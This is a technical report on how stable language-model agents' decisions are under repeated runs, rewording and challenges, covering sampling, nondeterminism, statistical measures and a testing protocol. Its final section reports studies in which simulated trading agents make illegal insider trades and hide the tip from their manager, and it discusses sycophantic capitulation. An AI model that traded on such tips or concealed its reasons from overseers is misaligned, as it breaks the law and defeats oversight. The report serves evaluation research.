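# How stable a language model agent's decisions are when prompts are repeated, reworded or challenged

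## What counts as a stable decision, and why a model's choice can vary

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, computing at each point which piece is likely to come next. People now also use these models to make decisions. A model's decisions are stable to the degree that it makes the same choice when given the same facts. Suppose a hospital gives a model the record of a patient with a fever and asks whether to start antibiotics tonight or wait for the laboratory result in the morning. The model recommends starting treatment. A nurse loses the answer and sends the identical record again, and this time the model recommends waiting. It gives a fluent justification both times.

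Cases like this raise two questions. The first is how to measure the instability, which means finding how often the recommendation would change if the hospital repeated the prompt, rephrased it or challenged the answer, and what to compare that number with. The second is what the instability means. The variation may reflect real uncertainty because the patient's case is close, or the model may have no settled ranking of what matters, in which case its justifications explain little. In this report, a decision is the option or action a model ends up with in one run, such as to treat or wait, trade or hold, or blame or excuse. Two answers that recommend the same treatment contain the same decision, even if every sentence differs.

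Some AI systems already make choices of this kind for real patients. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that Utah had approved Nolla Health's system to write patients' first acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review. Such review can catch a bad prescription, but a physician who reads one prescription at a time can't tell whether a second run on the same record would produce it again.

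### How chance enters a model's choice

A language model writes text in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure, the decoder, then selects one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The decoder can always take the most probable token, or it can pick at random according to the probabilities, so that a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) stress this separation between model and decoder in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs. Under controlled conditions, the model's calculation involves no chance, and the randomness comes from the decoder's selection.

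Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters each draw. In the simplest case only two tokens are in play, "treat" with score a and "wait" with score b. At temperature T the probability of "treat" is

P(treat) = exp(a/T) / (exp(a/T) + exp(b/T)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)/T))

The probability of "treat" depends only on the gap between the scores divided by the temperature. With scores one unit apart, a temperature of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Halving the temperature to 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the gap, raising the probability to about 88%. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability approaches 100%. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually picks the highest-scoring token instead.

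If each run independently picks "treat" with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Using the same figures, that is 39% at temperature 1 and 21% at temperature 0.5, so the nurse's experience can occur without any malfunction.

A low temperature makes a choice repeatable without making it better founded. A model can give the same answer on every run and still be extremely sensitive to wording. Suppose the gap between the scores for "treat" and "wait" is 0.01 instead of 1. At temperature 1, the model splits almost evenly, and anyone who runs the prompt twenty times will notice. At temperature 0, it recommends treatment all twenty times, which hides how close the scores are. A slight rephrasing that moves the gap to −0.01 then changes all twenty answers to "wait".

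A decision rarely depends on one token. Many current models write a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards its answer, and at ordinary settings the decoder samples every token of that trace as well. The final word's probability can therefore badly overstate how stable the decision is. If the trace focuses on the danger of untreated infection in 60% of runs and on the patient's drug allergy in the other 40%, and the final answer follows the trace 95% of the time, then one answer has a 95% probability at the last step of every run, but the model recommends treatment in only 59% of runs (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05).

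Users of several recent models cannot adjust the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error when a developer sets it to anything but the default, and that Claude Haiku 5.5 can do so too. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requires requests to omit the parameter unless the model's reasoning is switched off, which is not possible with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Testers of these models therefore see the variation at whatever setting the company has chosen, as customers do.

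### Why runs can still differ at temperature 0

A language model often gives different outputs for the same prompt even when it always takes the highest-scoring token, which should make its output identical each time. Anthropic warns in its documentation that, for models that accept a temperature setting, even a temperature of 0 will not give fully deterministic results.

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the computer doesn't store enough digits of the larger number to include the 0.1. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A model's scores come from vast numbers of additions, so changing the order can change the scores slightly.

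Thinking Machines, an AI company, argues that the order of additions changes between identical requests mainly because a server handles many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch affects how the software divides up each sum, and it depends on how busy the server is. The hospital's record can therefore receive slightly different scores at noon and at midnight, even though nothing in other users' requests leaks into the hospital's. Software that keeps the order of additions fixed whatever the batch size removes this effect, but runs more slowly. Another common explanation is that graphics processors run many calculations in parallel and add up the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines argues that this isn't the main cause, because the model's calculation comes out identical to the last bit when it is given exactly the same group of requests.

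Fixing the seed, the number that starts the decoder's random draws, makes those draws repeat. It does not prevent variation caused by changes in the batch or by the provider updating the model.

Most rounding differences do not affect a model's choice. If two scores are one unit apart, an error in the fourth decimal place cannot change which is higher. Rounding can change the choice when the top two scores are nearly equal, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*. They trace the errors through the network's early layers, the first stages of its calculation, where a tiny error either dies out or grows rapidly.

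Above temperature 0, numerical noise still matters mainly when two options are nearly tied. A small shift d in the gap between two scores changes the probability p by roughly p(1 − p)d/T, which is largest when p is one half and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes the same pattern in real models, with significant effects for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. If a decision flips at temperature 0, a tester can infer that two continuations had nearly equal scores somewhere in the text. But the near-tie may have been over a trivial phrase early in the reasoning trace, and the decision may have changed only because of the text that followed.

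### How an agent turns a small difference into a different outcome

An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools that act on the world. In Hydari and Iqbal's breakdown of each round, the model writes text, and the surrounding software extracts an action from it, such as a database query or a payment. A tool carries out the action and returns a result. The software then adds the result to the record that the model starts from in the next round.

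Their running example is a customer service agent handling a refund dispute. In one run the model writes a command to look up the order, and in another, a command to escalate the case to a human. The commands differ by only a few tokens, and ordinary sampling can determine which one the model writes. From then on, the two runs work from different records. The run that looked up the order may find that the parcel arrived on time and so refuse the refund, while the other never obtains the delivery date. Each outcome may be sensible given what its run found. A tester who compares only the final decisions will not see that the instability began at an early step that looked harmless.

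Longer tasks give runs more chances to diverge. If each step has an independent 2% chance of a departure that matters, a 30-step run has about a 45% chance of at least one (1 − 0.98^30). This calculation ignores recovery, but agents sometimes recover. For example, two runs can open files in a different order and write the same repair. So in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separately measure whether repeated runs succeed or fail alike and whether they take similar actions. In the insider trading scenario, where a simulated trading agent receives an illegal tip, the decision is whether the agent trades on it, and the order in which it reads its messages beforehand is only part of the path.

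A rerun is also a fair repetition only if the tester keeps the tools' outputs the same. If a share price changes between two runs, the agent may change its decision because of the new price.

### Which changes should change a decision

Users should want a decision to change when relevant facts change and stay the same otherwise. Stability alone is not enough, since a model that recommends waiting for every patient is perfectly stable but dangerous. For the patient with the fever, falling blood pressure and an allergy to the drug are relevant. The patient's surname is normally irrelevant, as is the order in which the prompt lists the two options. Relevance depends on the decision, so a person's weight matters to a drug dose but not to a parking fine.

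Researchers test decisions in four main ways, and a change of decision does not count equally against the model in all of them.

Resampling means running the same prompt again and recording whether the decision changes. The facts are identical in each run, so they can't justify a change, but a change is not always a fault. Choosing by chance between two options that are about equally good may do no harm, and may even show how close the case was. If one option is clearly better, though, variation means that some runs are wrong. Variation is also objectionable when two people with the same record have a claim to the same treatment, even if the case is close.

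Rewording changes names, phrasing or format but not the facts that bear on the decision. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". If the decision changes, that appears to be a fault, provided the facts are the same. Keeping them the same can be hard, since a new first name may change a patient's apparent sex, which matters to some diagnoses. The decision might also have changed without rewording, so testers compare the flip rate (the share of cases in which the decision differs from the model's baseline decision) with the noise floor (the flip rate from resampling alone).

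A change of decision is harder to judge when the prompt has been reframed, which means the facts stay the same but the point of view, the emphasis or the gain-or-loss description changes. For example, "of 100 patients who wait, 90 recover" and "of 100 patients who wait, 10 do not recover" report the same outcome. But a reader might take the wording as a cue, because a colleague who dwells on the ten may be hinting that the risk is too high. A change of decision after reframing is therefore not automatically a fault, though it is harder to justify when the prompt states the facts more completely, because a hint then has less to add.

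A challenge is a later message in which the user doubts or contradicts the model's answer. The right response depends on what the message contains. A model would be wrong to ignore new evidence, such as "The blood test has come back negative", but "I don't think that's right" gives no reason. Capitulation is giving up an answer after a challenge that contains no new evidence. Like praising weak work, it is a form of sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to put agreeing with or pleasing the user ahead of accuracy or good judgment.

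Giving in when a user pushes back seems to be a fault, because a patient's condition, for example, does not depend on the user's tone. But a specialist's unexplained doubt carries some information that a stranger's does not, and even a bare "are you sure?" can prompt the model to recheck its answer and find a real mistake. Testers can tell rechecking from mere yielding by challenging correct answers as well as wrong ones. A model that rechecks its work should keep most of its correct answers and fix some of the wrong ones, while a model that merely yields will abandon both.

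## How decision stability is measured

Every measure of stability starts from repeated runs. Suppose the hospital sends the feverish patient's record to the model many times, and the model recommends treatment in 70% of runs and waiting in the other 30%. Let p be the share of runs in which the model recommends treatment, so p = 0.7. Researchers calculate several measures of stability from p, and a reader who doesn't know which one a study reports can badly misjudge how stable the model is.

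### Measures for a single prompt

The flip rate is usually measured against the decision the model makes most often. Here that decision is to treat, so a new run flips with probability 1 − p, or 30%.

Testers have to estimate the baseline from a limited number of runs. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected models' verdicts on personal disputes posted to Reddit. They ran each unaltered dispute three times, took the most frequent verdict as the baseline, and excluded disputes on which all three runs differed. Three runs can easily produce the wrong baseline. If a model chooses between two decisions and makes one of them 70% of the time (p = 0.7), the less common decision will be the majority in 22% of three-run samples. A fourth, identical run will then differ from the estimated baseline 39% of the time, compared with 30% if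 the baseline were always the more common decision.

The chance that two runs disagree can be calculated without a baseline. With two options, it is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that choose one of them, so a 70/30 split gives 42%. With more than two options, it is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares.

Normalised entropy measures how widely the runs scatter over the options:

NE = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

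Here K is the number of options and each p is the share of runs that chose one of them. The result is 0 when all runs choose the same option and 1 when they divide evenly among all the options. A 70/30 split between two options scores 0.88. On van Nuenen and Sachdeva's scale, which has five possible verdicts, the same split scores 0.38, so entropies from studies with different numbers of options are not comparable. Entropy also rises steeply near unanimity. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues asked each model for ten recommendations on each of 50 two-option clinical dilemmas. If one of the ten recommendations differs from the other nine, the entropy is 0.47.

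Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, and average it over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and p = 0.7 gives 0.16. The score equals 1 minus twice the chance that two runs have different outcomes, so it rescales the same information. Because it only tracks success, it can miss changes in the decision. If the right action is a refund, and an agent refuses in one run and escalates the case in the next, both runs fail and count as consistent.

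Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, these are p^k and 1 − (1 − p)^k. Gupta (2025) warns in *ReliabilityBench* that real runs are often not independent. Testers who have more than k runs can estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If 7 of 10 runs succeed, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, which gives an estimate of 8%. Using 0.7 as p in p^5 gives 17%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average.

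The table applies these formulas to one case with two options, counting treatment as success for the two pass measures.

| Measure | Formula | p = 0.9 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate against the true baseline | 1 − p | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance that two runs disagree | 2p(1 − p) | 18% | 42% | 50% |
| Normalised entropy, two options | see above | 0.47 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)² | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0 |
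| Pass^5 | p^5 | 59% | 17% | 3% |
| Pass@5 | 1 − (1 − p)^5 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 97% |

An average success rate over many tasks can hide how consistent an agent is on each one. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems. One agent succeeded in 34.4% of runs on average, solved 52.9% of problems at least once in five attempts, and solved 15.5% on all five. If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every problem, those last two figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. The agent must therefore have solved some problems almost every time and others almost never.

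When the decision being studied is harmful, pass@k measures the risk. An agent that makes an illegal trade in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 independent runs.

### Why a flip rate needs a noise floor

A model that recommends treatment 70% of the time gives different recommendations in 42% of pairs of runs, even when the prompt is unchanged. If a tester changes the patient's surname and the new recommendation differs from an earlier one in 42% of comparisons, that isn't enough to show that the model is sensitive to names. The surname may have had no effect.

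*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, shows how rerunning the same prompts can change the interpretation of a result. When its developers removed all the examples from their prompts, the small flaws that the models extracted overlapped with the original set by only 0.680 on a scale from 0 to 1. But two runs of the original prompts overlapped by 0.683, so removing the examples made almost no difference beyond the chance variation between runs.

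The noise floor must also use the same statistic as the flip rate, because different statistics give different figures for the same model on the same prompt. At p = 0.7, a run departs from the most common decision 30% of the time, two runs disagree 42% of the time, and three runs are not unanimous 63% of the time.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's noise floor is the share of disputes on which three runs were not unanimous. It ranged from 3.9% to 13.4% by model and averaged 8.3%. But their flip rate compares one run with a baseline. If the runs on each dispute produce at most two different verdicts, the comparable noise floor is between one third and two thirds of the published one, or roughly 3% to 5.5% on average. The 7.5% flip rate they report for small text edits is within the published range but above the converted one, so some of those flips are probably due to the edits.

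Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, avoid this problem by computing both figures in the same way. They gave four models about 400 questions in seven equivalent wordings each, with five runs per wording at a temperature of 0.7, and measured how often two answers to the same question differed in correctness. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this happened 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% when it was different. Different wordings produced more disagreement in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. In the remaining one, the model answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, which left little room for disagreement.

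Testers who measure pass^k by repeating one prompt overestimate how reliable a model will be for people who each phrase the request differently. Faghih and colleagues found that spreading five attempts over five wordings, instead of repeating one, lowered the chance that all five succeed by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points.

### Separating the effect of wording from chance

Spread is the highest rate of a decision across a set of wordings minus the lowest. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, defined it for accuracy. They used rules to generate equivalent layouts of a prompt that differed only in features such as separators, spaces, capital letters and option labels. Across 53 tasks, the median spread over ten layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by as much as 76 points. The models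 they tested are now several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. Their recommendation to report a range of results instead of a single score is still useful.

Spread depends on only two of the wordings. Cramér's V uses them all. The tester makes a table with a row for each wording and a column for each decision, then works out what each cell would contain if wording made no difference. The statistic χ² is the sum over all cells of (observed − expected)² / expected. For n runs in total,

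V = √(χ² / (n × (m − 1)))

where m is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. V is 0 if the decision is unrelated to the wording and 1 if the relationship is as strong as possible.

The variance of the decisions shows what these measures capture. Take one case with five wordings, for which a model recommends treatment at rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Count each recommendation to treat as 1 and each recommendation to wait as 0. The average is 0.5, so the total variance of a run with a randomly chosen wording is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This total has two parts:

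- The variance between wordings is the average squared distance of the five rates from 0.5. Four of them are 0.4 away, so it is (4 × 0.16 + 0) / 5 = 0.128.
- The variance within wordings is the average of p(1 − p). It is (4 × 0.09 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.122.

The two parts add up to a total variance of 0.25. Wording accounts for about 51% of it, and chance within each wording accounts for the rest. When there are two possible decisions and every wording has the same number of runs, V² equals the share of variance between wordings, so V = √0.512, or about 0.72.

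Now take a second model that recommends treatment half the time on every wording.

| | Model affected by wording | Model evenly split on every wording |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate of treatment | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spread | 0.8 | 0 |
| Variance between wordings | 0.128 | 0 |
| Variance within wordings | 0.122 | 0.25 |
| Disagreement, same wording | 24% | 50% |
| Disagreement, different wordings | 56% | 50% |
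| Cramér's V | 0.72 | 0 |

The average rate alone cannot distinguish the two models, although they need different remedies. A hospital could remove about half of the first model's variance by always using the same wording, but it would still have to decide which wording to trust. Using the same wording would not reduce the second model's variance.

A flip rate can fail to show that wording affects the first model's decisions, depending on which wording the tester uses as the baseline. If the baseline is the first wording, resampling flips 10% of decisions, and switching to the other four wordings flips 60% on average. If it is the middle wording, resampling flips 50%, and switching also flips 50% on average. Wording then appears to have no effect, because the wordings that push towards treatment cancel out those that push towards waiting.

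Estimating the two parts requires more than one run per wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions with typos, stray characters, added context and paraphrases, and attributed up to half of a model's variance in correctness to these changes. They ran each version only once, so, as they acknowledge, this share also includes chance and is an upper limit. The same method would count nearly all the variance of the evenly split model above as sensitivity to the prompt.

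In a study with many cases, decisions vary between cases as well as between runs of the same case, since a model may treat almost every patient with sepsis and almost none with a cold. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, which is the share of total variance that lies between cases. A high value can mean that runs of the same case agree or that the cases are very different from one another. For example, a model is equally erratic in two studies if the variance between runs is 0.05 in both, but the correlation is 0.8 in the study where the variance between cases is 0.20 and 0.5 in the one where it is 0.05.

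The share of variance from each source also depends on what researchers measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the models' ideas were, but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas they produced. Chance variation between runs accounted for 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas. A single figure for a model's sensitivity to prompts therefore means little unless the task and outcome are also given.

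### Errors from too few runs, wordings or cases

Spread, the gap between the highest and lowest measured rates, is never negative, so if the true spread is zero, chance can only increase the measured one. Suppose five wordings all have a true rate of 50%, and a tester runs each 300 times. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.25/300), or 2.9 percentage points, and the spread is about 7 points on average. With 20 wordings and 300 runs each, the average spread is about 11 points. With five wordings and only 20 runs each, it is about 26 points.

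When wording has a real effect, spread also grows with the number of wordings tested, because a larger set is more likely to include an extreme one. For this reason, Sclar and colleagues treat their results from ten layouts as a lower limit on the true spread. Spreads from different studies are comparable only if the studies used similar numbers of wordings and runs.

An agent that never makes the illegal trade in 300 runs could still make it occasionally. The 95% upper limit on its true rate is the value of q for which (1 − q)^300 = 0.05, which is about 1%. When no events are observed, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. At a rate of 1%, an agent that handles 10,000 such situations would break the law about 100 times. Ten identical answers are much weaker evidence, because a model that makes the other decision in a quarter of runs could plausibly produce them.

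Small numbers of runs also inflate outcome consistency. Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times. An agent whose success probability p is 1/2 has a true score of 0, but five runs can't split evenly. They split 3 to 2 with probability 20/32, which scores 0.04, 4 to 1 with probability 10/32, which scores 0.36, and 5 to 0 with probability 2/32, which scores 1. The average is 0.2. In general, K runs add 4p(1 − p)/K to the expected score. Multiplying the estimated p(1 − p) by K/(K − 1) removes the bias, although individual tasks can then have negative scores. Rabanser and colleagues say they use the biased version. They also acknowledge a mistake in the formula in an earlier preprint, so scores from different versions of the paper may not be comparable.

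More runs cannot make up for too few cases. Fifteen hundred runs of one trading scenario give a precise estimate for that scenario but almost no information about others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise from repeated runs, which averaging reduces, from the noise due to the choice of questions. Testers gain the most precision by comparing two conditions on the same questions and averaging over several runs. For two typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that this lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies when comparing two wordings of the same cases.

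Measuring stability requires repeated runs even at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's success rate on 500 problems differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs, and the variation was no smaller at temperature 0.

### Whether a rewording keeps the facts

Most researchers now use another language model to write the rewordings, which do not always keep the facts of the original. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o. In one of their published examples, the original task asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The reworded version says that the tower is in France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. In another example, from a stronger setting that they did not use for their main results, a traveller who "would like to depart after 11 AM" becomes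 one who wants "nothing before 11 AM", which turns a preference into a requirement.

Researchers use several methods to check that an altered prompt still poses the same problem. Faghih and colleagues had language models judge whether each rewording was equivalent, and human reviewers agreed with the models on 97% to 98% of 1,072 pairs. Two reviewers read 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's altered disputes and judged that all kept the central conflict, though only 94% passed every check. Romanou and colleagues required that a change leave the correct answer the same and remove nothing needed to reach it, and 99.8% of the versions in their sample kept all the crucial information.

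If 3% of rewordings change a relevant fact, those errors could account for all of a 3-point excess over the noise floor. Romanou and colleagues' criterion is also hard to apply to moral dilemmas, because they have no agreed correct answer. Textual similarity scores are a poor substitute, because inserting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing its score. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), which studies how AI systems recommend brands, argues that two prompts are equivalent only relative to a task. Adding "for a small nonprofit" to a prompt, for example, may rightly change the recommendation.

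Model-written rewordings may also be too easy a test of stability. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases by GPT-4o lowered most models' performance far less than typos did, and they suggest that the paraphrases may have standardised the language in a way that helps models. If so, a test that relies on such paraphrases would underestimate the instability that real users encounter.

### Whether the scoring creates the flips

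Some reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. The broadest case for this is in *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. For multiple-choice questions, traditional scoring checks which option the model gives the highest probability, without reading the model's answer. For open questions, it often looks for a fixed string and marks a synonym wrong. Much of the variation disappeared when another model judged the meaning of the answers. On a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. The objection applies directly to Sclar and colleagues, whose main figures rely on the probabilities of the options.

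A later study, *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), describes an effect created entirely by a scoring rule. Models received either no hint or a wrong hint. The scoring program marked 154 of 400 answers correct without the hint and none of 400 with it, a drop of 38.5 percentage points. Every answer it marked wrong contained the correct answer followed by a source marker, which the prompt had asked for but the program did not expect. Once the researchers deleted the markers, all 800 answers were correct, so the hint had changed only how often the models added them.

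However, average accuracy can stay the same while a model gets different questions right under each template, so Hua and colleagues' evidence does not show that models' answers to individual questions are stable. Rabanser and colleagues' measure of prompt robustness has the same weakness, because it divides the success rate on reworded tasks by the rate on the originals and ignores which tasks succeeded. When people checked a sample of the model answers from Hua and colleagues' study, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect across the 12 templates for 73% of questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Agreement across all 12 templates is a demanding standard, and without repeated runs of the same template it is impossible to tell how much of the variation on the other questions was due to chance.

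Faghih and colleagues answered much of the objection. They judged open answers by meaning, checked mathematical answers symbolically and measured the effect of resampling separately. Rewording a prompt still changed whether the answer was correct more often than resampling alone did. It is probably the case that crude scoring exaggerated the earlier figures, sometimes enormously, but that a real effect remains.

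Decisions are easiest to measure when they are actions. In the insider trading scenario, software can record whether the agent placed the trade. Measurement is less reliable when someone has to interpret free text. Two people sorted free-text answers from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study into five verdicts. They chose the same verdict only 66% of the time, though they agreed on whether the narrator was at fault 89% of the time. The sample deliberately included many ambiguous answers, but some apparent changes in decision between fixed-format and free-text answers must still come from the labelling.

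Using a model as the judge adds another source of instability. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a model judge can match human ratings well on average while its verdicts on individual items flip with the wording of its instructions. If the tested model and the judge both vary, the measured flip rate includes both sources of variation. A tester can measure the judge's share by having it grade the same saved answers twice.

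The answer format may also change the decision. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) cites studies in which models' answers about values and politics shifted with the order of the options, their labels, or a requirement to choose one. Chandak and colleagues therefore randomised the order of the two treatments and let models answer freely, because a rigid format might cut the reasoning short. A second model extracted each decision, and its readings matched a human's on all 50 answers checked. By the rule of three, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

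Refusals need to be counted separately from answers, because a model that refuses ten times looks perfectly stable under a measure that counts identical outputs. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) marks the variation in a model's answers as undefined when fewer than two are valid.

### A minimum protocol

A study that aims to show how much wording affects a model's decisions needs at least the following:

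1. Define the possible decisions in advance, including refusal, and choose the main measure before seeing any results.
2. Test many separate cases, including some in which one option is clearly right. A study of a single scenario should limit its conclusions to that scenario.
3. Write at least ten wordings of each case, using more than one writer or model. Have people who do not know the model's decisions confirm that each wording keeps the relevant facts, and report how many they rejected.
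4. Hold everything else constant. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the method of scoring. Mix the original and reworded runs over the same period, so that an update by the provider does not look like an effect of wording.
5. Run every wording several times, including the original. For a single case with rates near 50%, a tester needs about 390 runs per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two wordings, and about 95 runs for a 20-point difference. With several hundred cases, five runs per wording can be enough, because chance errors average out across cases.
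6. Read a random sample of the raw answers, including those that the software scored as unchanged, without knowing which wording produced them.
7. Report the rate for each wording, and compare disagreement between wordings with disagreement within one wording, computed in the same way. Calculate the margin of error from the variation between cases, since repeated runs of one case are not independent evidence about others.

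## Agents in simulated work, with the task repeated and reworded

Researchers test how an agent makes decisions at work by giving it a simulated job. The agent receives a role, some messages and a set of tools, and software records what it does. Because the job is simulated, a crime the agent commits harms nobody, and researchers can run the same situation hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time.

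### The insider trading scenario

Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, had GPT-4 act as a trading agent for a firm in danger of bankruptcy. A colleague wrote to the agent that a company whose shares had been falling was about to announce a surprise merger, and added that management would be unhappy if anyone traded on the tip. GPT-4 often made the illegal trade, and it hid the tip when its manager later asked for its reasons. The rate of illegal trades changed when the researchers altered the pressure on the agent, its instructions about breaking the law or the risk of getting caught.

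The Aithos Foundation, which researches how reliably AI systems make decisions, later used the scenario to measure stability. Its main metric is the violation rate, the share of runs in which the agent makes the illegal trade.

*Low Temperature Evaluations* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025) ran the scenario on six models at a range of temperatures. DeepSeek and Qwen made the trade in about 3% to 5% of runs at temperature 0 and in about 30% to 50% at 0.7. Their rates rose most steeply below 0.3. Mistral's rate started high and fell as the temperature rose. The Claude and GPT models' rates stayed near zero at every temperature.

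DeepSeek's rise and Mistral's decline may have the same cause, because a higher temperature makes the odds between two options more even. If so, Mistral's decline is not a sign of greater caution. Testing only at temperature 0 can mislead, because DeepSeek broke the law in about 3% of runs at 0 but in about half of them at 0.5, a setting a company might well use. Henselmans and Prinzhorn found that results varied by 3% to 10% from run to run even at temperature 0.

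### Rewording the scenario

Two weeks later the same researchers published *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (2025), which compared the original scenario with 36 new versions in nine sets of four. Some sets changed the name of the agent, its manager, the firm or the stock. Others changed sentence structure, punctuation or layout, or rewrote the whole scenario. They ran seven models 300 times on each version at a temperature of 0.7.

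Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B refused to trade almost without exception. The other four models, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B, all responded to changes in both wording and formatting. Llama had the largest spread, at 88.7 percentage points. Changing only the name of the firm that employed the agent had a large effect on it:

| Name of the firm | Llama-3.3-70B's violation rate |
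|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |
| WhiteStone Inc (original) | 77.3% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. If all 37 formulations had a true rate of 50%, the highest and lowest rates from 300 runs of each would differ by about 12 points on average. Henselmans and Prinzhorn also ran the original scenario in six batches of 300, and the rates varied much less between batches than between formulations.

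Based on the four rates in the table, the firm's name explains only about 15% of the variance in Llama's individual decisions (Cramér's V = 0.38). Two runs with the same name would disagree 39% of the time, and two with different names 47% of the time. Llama's decisions would therefore still be unpredictable if a firm always used one name, although the choice of name could double the number of illegal trades.

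Paraphrases and rewrites had larger effects than names or formatting, but some of them changed more than the wording. In one published example, the agent's name changes from Alpha to Gekko, the surname of the insider trader in the film *Wall Street*. The tip comes from "a contact" instead of "a reliable source", and the merger becomes an acquisition that the company will announce tomorrow. A careful human trader might also act differently if the source were less reliable or the date closer. The results for the firm's name are better evidence of instability, because a name does not indicate whether the trade is legal or profitable, although "Phoenix" might at most suggest a recovery from ruin.

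### Why the published wording drew more violations

All four unstable models broke the law more often with the original wording than on average across the new ones. Henselmans and Prinzhorn had expected the opposite, because developers might have trained their models to behave well in such a well-known scenario. They suggested that the rewordings may have removed subtle cues that push models towards trading, or that models may have learned to imitate the misconduct from descriptions of the scenario in their training data. Scheurer and colleagues had included a canary string in their dataset so that developers could identify the text and leave it out of training data, but developers do not always filter out every copy.

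In a follow-up, Libert and Henselmans (2026), in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*, looked for the cause. They wrote 200 new versions of the prompt, 50 each that were much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer than the original, and ran each version 100 times per model. The full analysis, Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, describes several patterns:

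- Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade.
- Llama 3.3 made it in more than 85% of runs on the published prompt but almost never on the much shorter versions. Its rates on the remaining versions were high on average but varied widely.
- Qwen 3 made it in about 31% of runs on the published prompt and at similar rates on versions of similar length, but almost never on much shorter or much longer ones.
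- Claude Haiku 3, Qwen 2 and two Mistral models also did worst near the published prompt.
- Llama 2 broke the law more often as prompts grew longer, and the published prompt did not stand out from others of its length.

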